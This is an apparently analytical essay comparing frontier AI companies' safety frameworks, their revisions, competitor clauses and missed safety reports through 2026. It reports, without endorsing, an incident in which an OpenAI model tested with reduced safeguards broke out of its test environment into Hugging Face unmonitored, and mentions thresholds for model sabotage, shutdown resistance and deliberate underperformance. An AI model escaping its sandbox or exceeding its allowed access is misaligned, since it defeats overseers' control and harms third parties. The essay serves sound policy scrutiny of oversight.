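# The argument that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks are also weak

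## What the frameworks promise and what the critics claim

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Severe risks include a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The frameworks don't cover wrong answers, bias or most everyday complaints about chatbots. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of February 2025, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft had each published one, though xAI's was still a draft.

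No law required these documents when the companies began writing them. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them for legislation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

Observers often sort the seven companies into two tiers, with serious safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and weaker ones at Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Critics reply that the three leaders' frameworks are weak too. This criticism has considerable merit, but it combines complaints that need quite different evidence, and each is hard to judge without knowing what a framework requires of a company.

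### One rule from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in the summer of 2026, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protection. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards against misuse, theft or loss of control "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans a release. The passages that set out these requirements appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

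Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, triggered the Critical half of that rule in August 2026. OpenAI tested the model in the first days of the month and announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities. That was enough to trigger the rule, without proof that Astra had those abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model is Critical if it can, without a person's help, find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets, given only a broad aim. No earlier OpenAI model had gone above High.

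OpenAI then added safeguards. It isolated its test environments, reduced the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every run in which Astra acted as an agent. It also tightened storage of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A Safety Advisory Group inside OpenAI makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them.

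The last step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the necessary safeguards are not ready. OpenAI halted any Astra work that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company still had only "preliminary evidence" about the threshold on 18 August. By then it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). New monitoring added roughly 20% to computing costs wherever it ran. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company planned to release the model soon and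 to keep the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers.

This episode makes a fairly good case for safety frameworks, because OpenAI measured something, found it alarming and slowed down to its own real disadvantage. But OpenAI also judged for itself how much ability counts as Critical, what "sufficiently minimize" means and when the pause could end. Earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. On 18 August, while still applying the rule, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

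### What the companies promised governments

Critics also hold the companies to two sets of voluntary promises. The White House announced the first set on 21 July 2023, with commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI, which Elon Musk had made public only that month, did not take part.

The signatories promised to let staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to share what they learned about risks, to protect unreleased weights, and to give outsiders a way to report flaws. They also promised to report publicly on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The promise of public reports matters most for later disputes because it is easy to check. Companies usually meet it by releasing a model card or system card with the model, which describes its tests, limits and risks. Google's delay in publishing the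 one for Gemini 2.5 Pro became a well-known grievance. The other promises covered labels for AI-generated content, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. All the promises applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, and none set a threshold of danger or committed a company to a pause.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including all seven discussed here, and METR counts four more since. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not.

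The Seoul promise is a commitment to pause, and Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft made it too. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them very high can keep the promise without ever pausing.

### The seven frameworks

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)), has four thresholds:

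- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- standing in for the rare experts whom a team would need to make novel ones;
- being in a position to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of top research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not unilaterally promise to follow the industry recommendations. It labels its current safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher numbers for more dangerous models, and keeps ASL-3 protections for the known-weapons threshold.

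At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. In one, it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over everybody else. In the other, every rival with such a model can already make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Neither applies if several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless, though Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

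OpenAI's rule is the one described above. In May 2026 the company also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its list of risks is the longest of the seven and includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, an internal governance body has to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is under control. The language on pausing is soft, since a response plan may involve putting deployment or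 development on hold but does not have to.

Company insiders are also in charge at the other four. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decisions at Microsoft, a leadership team makes them at Meta, and Amazon's evaluators report threshold crossings to senior leadership. xAI names staff members as "owners" of particular risks. The table shows all seven frameworks as METR recorded them in December 2025, when Anthropic was still on version 2.2. METR looked for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a process for updates.

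| Company | Framework | Risks it covers | Elements METR did not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber | None |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | None |
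| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyber; chemical and biological | None |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Halting development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Halting development; full-ability tests; timetable for tests |

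METR's list of nine elements does not cleanly separate the three leaders from the other four companies, because Meta and Microsoft also have all nine. The leaders were almost certain to have every element, since METR drew up the list in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then checked whether later frameworks had the same elements.

The companies are spoken of as two tiers partly because the three leaders were for a while the only ones of the seven with frameworks. The other four published theirs after promising to at Seoul. The division also reflects differences that a checklist of components doesn't show. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model whose help is available elsewhere may not count, and Meta leaves out automated AI research and loss of control. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards"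 with little further detail. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize". But the leaders' wording is not always firmer. Meta writes that it "will stop development" of a model with critical risks it cannot mitigate, which is a firmer commitment than any Google DeepMind makes. Outside assessors have also scored the companies, and their rankings have done much to sustain the idea of two tiers.

### Three claims that critics run together

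Critics of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tend to make three claims, often together. They say the frameworks are inadequate, meaning that too much risk would remain even if a company followed them fully. They say the companies have weakened the frameworks, so their lead over other companies is shrinking. And they say the companies do not reliably follow the frameworks, so differences in wording matter little.

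A critic can prove that all three leaders' frameworks are inadequate without showing that the tier gap is any smaller. Inadequacy is judged by comparing each framework with the risks it is meant to address, whereas the tier gap is a comparison between frameworks. For example, if a river rises ten metres in its worst floods, a six-metre wall and a two-metre wall are both inadequate, but the six-metre wall still protects its town from a five-metre flood.

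To show that a framework is inadequate, critics need a standard and a reason to think the framework misses it. Setting the standard is the hard part. METR noted in its March 2025 edition that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be. Anthropic has supplied a standard of sorts in its column of industry-wide recommendations, which describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". For AI that can automate research, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety on its own. It argues that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to the least careful developer. That may be right, and it answers the charge of bad faith, but it does not make the framework adequate.

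The evidence that the frameworks have weakened comes from comparing successive versions, and a single revision can show both weakening and improvement. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the fact that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the same document "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

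Anthropic had earlier promised, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had said so.

Clear weakening by the leaders would not be enough to show that the gap is closing, because the gap also depends on the other four companies. Even without any weakening by the leaders, it could close if those companies strengthened their frameworks. Between March and December 2025, by METR's count, xAI added accountability measures and conditions for halting deployment but dropped its timetable for tests, while Meta added a timetable.

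Claims about compliance need evidence of what a company did, such as when it ran its tests, what it published with each model and whether its safeguards were in place at release. The record is uneven because critics can find more lapses at companies that promise and publish more. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website the lapses it found in its first year under the RSP, including a round of tests that finished three days late. That lapse would be an odd reason to rank Anthropic below a company that set no deadline. Broken promises would erase the gap between the tiers only if the leaders fell so far short of their frameworks that their practice was no better than that of the other four companies.

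The complaint that companies weaken their frameworks is also in some tension with the complaint that they don't comply with them. If companies ignore their frameworks, the public loses very little when they delete a promise. A critic who is alarmed by each deletion is assuming that the promises constrained the company at least somewhat.

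## How the three leaders rewrote their rules

Anthropic built its first RSP, in September 2023, around tests with pass marks. One set of tasks measured whether a model could take early steps towards copying itself and surviving without human help. If the model passed at least half of them, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic could get around the rule by deciding afterwards that a test had been too cautious, but anyone who knew the score could tell whether the rule applied.

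### Anthropic loosens its tests

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of that system. The table compares the old and new rules as Anthropic describes them in the policy's changelog. "Effective compute" combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to replicate autonomously | A threshold that triggers stricter safeguards | A "checkpoint" that triggers more testing and faster preparation |
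| How Anthropic judges a model | Tests specified beforehand | A written case that the model is far enough from each threshold |
| Interval between full assessments | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months of later improvements | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of later improvements |
| Margin for error | A sixfold buffer | An informal estimate of how further scaling and research would change the results |
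| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific technical and operational measures | Overall standards that the safeguards must meet |

Anthropic had a reason for each change. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early. The three-month interval had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said one lesson of the first year was that the policy needed more flexibility. The company kept its pause commitment.

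SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the revision a step backwards and cut Anthropic's score. The criticism is understandable, because outsiders can check a model's test score against a pass mark much more easily than they can check a company's opinion that the model is "sufficiently far" from danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the written case is good enough, and both work for a company that earns money by releasing models.

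Critics sometimes make the 2023 policy sound stricter than it was, since it did not fully specify any test. The new rule also shifted the burden of proof. Staff now had to argue that a model was safe enough, whereas before they could continue until a test result required them to stop. If the tests are poor, the new rule could catch a danger that the old one would miss.

The revision also created a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. In it, Anthropic promised written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought internal critics and outside experts into the process. But the company gave little explanation for demoting autonomous replication. It wrote that it no longer believed such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3 protection. The changelog contains no evidence to support that change of mind.

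In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another early promise, which was to define the tests for each higher safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise would have stopped the company from writing the rules for a dangerous model after building it. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision of its framework added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

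In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant weapons risk came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. The argument is respectable, but the timing was poor, because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

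### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further than all of these. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did, and pause if it could not. It now promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or when every relevant rival has contained the risk.

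Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to the least careful developer and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

That admission weakens the case for the change. The October 2024 policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to. Any company that believes it is more responsible than its competitors can also use the same argument to conclude that the world is better off if it keeps going, and very few companies believe they are less responsible.

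Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he expects some of them to be upset. He is right about the text, since Anthropic never gave anyone the power to hold it to its commitment to pause. But breaking a promise can harm a company even when it is legally free to break it. While the commitment stood, Anthropic would have had to retract it in public before releasing an under-protected model. Now that the commitment is gone, a decision to release such a model would attract less notice.

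Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress against them. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but also says it wants them to provide the kind of "forcing function" (a deadline or obligation that makes people do difficult work) that it considers a past success of the RSP. Much of that force presumably came from the consequences of falling short. Anthropic does say it will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

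The Risk Reports are a more solid gain, because they require Anthropic to be more open about its decisions to accept risk than any earlier version of its policy did. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of its released models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It must describe the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. When it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to press for regulation.

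Outside review is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic chooses reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, shows them a nearly complete report and lets them publish criticism. But review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review in other cases. This was an improvement because the trust is separate from the managers whose judgement is under review.

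Much therefore depends on what "highly capable" means, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. A model meets the definition if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

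Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.1, in April 2026, and again in version 3.4, in July. The July revision settled how the threshold applies if AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress slow down. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, then AI accounts for half of all progress. The model would still not meet the second test, because the overall pace had not risen. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which would show up as acceleration. That aim is sensible, but it means the duties attached to the threshold might not take effect until AI had taken over a large part of the research.

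The other 2026 revisions strengthened Anthropic's policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when neither of its two delay promises applies. Version 3.4 restricted fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas all regular-clearance staff had previously received them. But it also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version.

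### OpenAI narrows its list, then outgrows it

OpenAI's first framework covered more subjects than its current one. Under that framework, OpenAI tracked cyber risks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). It graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could not develop it further if any of those grades was Critical.

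In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and dropped the Low and Medium grades. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. To stay on the list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

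*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to handle many aspects of persuasion. But the old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, and a public-information campaign would be little use against such a model. The essay argues that a company should be "tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems". That principle also counts against dropping the lower grades, since a model's move from Low to Medium gives more warning than a rating of "not High".

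OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, which still sets no High or Critical threshold for it. The legal-compliance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 does cover harmful manipulation, so regulators seem to have partly reversed the removal.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models given further training on narrower material. OpenAI had not listed this change in its summary. A model that looks harmless in its general form might become more dangerous after training on specialist biology, so tests of the general form can miss the most worrying version. An unlisted cut like this is worse than an announced one, because readers who trust the company's list of changes will not know to look for it.

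According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI also began to rely more on automated tests to release products faster, though it kept some human-led testing. This change is not clearly a loss, because automation can make testing more frequent as well as cheaper, but it makes the quality of the automated tests more important.

Critics have also complained that OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework does let leaders do this, but they had much the same power in 2023, so it is evidence that the rules are inadequate, not that they got weaker. The 2025 version gave the advisory group more information by requiring staff to write Safeguards Reports on what protections a model has and how well they work, alongside reports on its capabilities.

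In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible and was glad to see a prominent treatment of misaligned models inside the company. The old framework had covered alignment in one sentence. But he objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the 2025 text, because a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk can be strict or lax depending on how sure the company has to be.

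OpenAI's framework was also out of date by the time the company announced its rewrite in August 2026. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

So far OpenAI has tightened its working rules without publishing the new framework. It previously monitored its internal deployments and its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It now also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules apply earlier than those in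 the 2025 framework, which required safeguards during development only once a model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the three tracked categories from 2025.

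The delay matters because a blog post is easier to abandon than a framework. Still, in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's practice became stricter than its published framework, even though this considerably set back its research. That is evidence against the claim that the company only ever loosens its rules.

### Google DeepMind swaps a number for an adverb

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its FSF in September 2025 and updated it again in April 2026. SaferAI compared version 3.0 with version 2.0 and found that some thresholds had become vaguer. Version 2.0 defined one level of danger in AI research partly by a "2x" acceleration in progress, but version 3.0 replaced that figure with a requirement that progress be substantially faster.

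Replacing "2x" with "substantially" resembles what Anthropic did in October 2024, and is open to the same objection, that the company can decide what counts after seeing the result. Two people can disagree about whether progress has doubled, but they know what they are disagreeing about. But Anthropic's struggle with a doubling threshold suggests that the number is less helpful than it looks. Anthropic had to specify what baseline it would use, over how many generations of models, and what to do if AI merely offset a slowdown elsewhere. It rewrote the definition twice in four months and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A bare "2x" would have raised most of those questions too. It would have been better to keep the number and explain how to measure it.

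In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It expanded its treatment of misaligned models that might resist attempts to direct, change or shut them down. Earlier versions had concentrated on public releases, but this one extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. That closed a serious gap, since a model that can speed up AI research may be dangerous well before any customer sees it.

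Google DeepMind made some of its rules harder to check while applying them to more risks and situations. Whether this weakens the framework depends on how much one trusts the company to apply vague rules strictly. SaferAI gives that trust little weight, which is reasonable for an outside assessor that can't verify whether the company does so.

### When a rival is careless

All three companies also have a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company lower its requirements because a rival has weaker ones. OpenAI's attracted the most attention when it appeared in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions, which it set out in a post quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*:

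- it must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic was the first to include such an exception. In its October 2024 RSP, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic has needed this exception less since version 3.0, because it no longer promises to meet the full standard alone. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. The company says its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in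 the field adopt similar ones, and it attaches no conditions like OpenAI's.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test rests on much the same reasoning, since it too makes one company's duties depend on what others have released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, meaning the harm that could follow, but finds its trigger for safeguards too high. Meta compares its model with others earlier than OpenAI does, while deciding whether the model is dangerous at all, so the public may never learn that a rival's carelessness affected the answer. OpenAI has to classify the model first and then announce that it is lowering the requirements, which gives critics a chance to object.

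But OpenAI's conditions would not necessarily stop risk from building up in small steps. Suppose a careless company releases a model that creates ten units of risk. A second company relaxes its safeguards and adds one unit, which it can plausibly call a minor increase. A third does the same, measuring its one unit against a total of eleven. After five such decisions the risk has risen from ten units to fifteen, although no company has raised the existing total by more than a tenth. Each could also meet the fourth condition by keeping its safeguards slightly better than the careless company's, because that condition ties the minimum standard to the worst developer.

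The argument for these clauses is strongest where one dangerous model can substitute for another. A criminal who can get weapon instructions from one unguarded model gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for misaligned AI, because a model that sabotages its developer is a separate hazard, however many others exist. None of the three companies limits its clause to risks where models are substitutes.

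OpenAI did not invoke its clause when Astra approached the Critical threshold. That is only one case, and the clause did not clearly apply, since OpenAI had not accused any rival of releasing a comparable model without protection. It would be harder for OpenAI not to invoke the clause if a competitor had released such a model and was taking its customers.

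## Whether the companies did what they promised

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. The company called it the most capable Gemini so far and had promised governments a public report for that sort of release, but it published the report late and in parts.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Most of the dates below come from TIME and from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group behind a later protest letter.

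- 25 March 2025: Google opened the model to the public. Within days it had extended access to hundreds of millions of free users.
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google had already run safety tests, Doshi said, and would publish a card at the production launch.
- 16 April: Google published a six-page model card.
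- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- Late June: Google published a longer report, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.
- 29 August: PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international commitments.

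Google's "experimental" label is a poor excuse. Doshi described the release as a limited one to gather feedback, but Google had just given the model to all its free users, explaining on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". The lawmakers were right to reply that the label does not cancel a company's safety obligations, since anyone who wants help with a weapon can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

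Google told TIME in August that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got access to the model only after its release. But in the same exchange, Google listed the institute among those who check its models "as part of our development process". Most readers would take that to mean that the institute had tested this model before its release. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In April, it had not answered direct questions about whether the institute had access.

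Google denied breaking any promise, though its denial is more convincing for some promises than for others. In April it told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had broken a promise was "inaccurate". In August it said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the promise, which sets no deadline. Google did eventually publish, so it is hard to prove that it broke the promise as worded. But it did break the spirit of the promise, because a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for three weeks.

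The Seoul commitments required Google to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran its tests before release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected from the sparse model card that the testing was unfinished, but the lack of detail is weak evidence of that. The wording also let Google decide how much outside testing it needed, and even PauseAI accuses it of violating only the spirit of this commitment. That accusation is fair, because the institute's findings came too late to affect the release.

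Google's position is weakest on a third promise, also made in Seoul, to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess its models. On any ordinary reading, Google broke the letter of this promise for about five months. It left reporters' questions unanswered in April and did not mention the institute's role until August. It could have kept the promise by saying that no government had tested the model. Google could argue that this promise had no deadline either, but leaving a direct question unanswered goes beyond being late.

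Google has since been much quicker to publish. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the same date for the model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers far more than the six-page card of 2025, with sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model notices tests and deliberately underperforms. The company last updated Argon's card on 13 October 2026, but the list gives only the latest update for each card, so it does not show whether Argon's was ready on launch day.

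The same list, whose latest entry is from 5 November, has no card for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and made it available to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The missing card would be a lapse only if Google still had not published one by 10 November.

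### Missing and thin reports at other companies

Google was not alone in 2025. The table compares its delay with four other cases.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | The release was experimental |
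| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Within days, but about as brief as Google's first card | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | By 20 August | None reported |

OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report is only slightly better than Google's "experimental" label. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025) that the model would not get a separate system card because it was not at the frontier. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released two days later, did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell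 whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

OpenAI's White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, so whether OpenAI broke it depends on what that phrase means. If it means the state of the art in July 2023, OpenAI owed the public a report, since GPT-4o itself dates from 2024. If the standard rises with every new release, OpenAI did not owe one. The second reading would let a company keep releasing more dangerous models without reports as long as each was slightly behind the best one available.

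xAI has no such defence for Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes the model as setting a new state of the art, yet the card's "last updated" date is about six weeks after the release. TIME reported as late as 29 August that xAI had not published a safety report at all, so the card evidently attracted little notice.

On this evidence, the gap between the leaders and the other four was narrow in 2025. Google and xAI each released a flagship model before publishing a safety document for it, and Google's delay was about three weeks shorter. Meta was faster than Google, publishing a card almost at once, but its card contained as little as Google's. OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1, though that model was less important to OpenAI's range than Grok 4 was to xAI's. Anthropic does not appear in the table, so these cases support criticism of only two of the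 three leaders.

The other companies have also improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers tests for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation under the company's own framework, as well as measures of malicious use and loss of control. Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for a later model, Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report alongside documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even a document published on time can fail the demanding test it proposes, which is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains.

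### OpenAI's 2026 record

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports both its critics and its defenders. The July breach of Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

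This was not clearly a breach of the Preparedness Framework, though critics sometimes count it as a broken promise. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the rule on safeguards during development did not apply. The more serious complaint is that a company could follow its framework and still lose control of a model, which suggests that the rules are inadequate.

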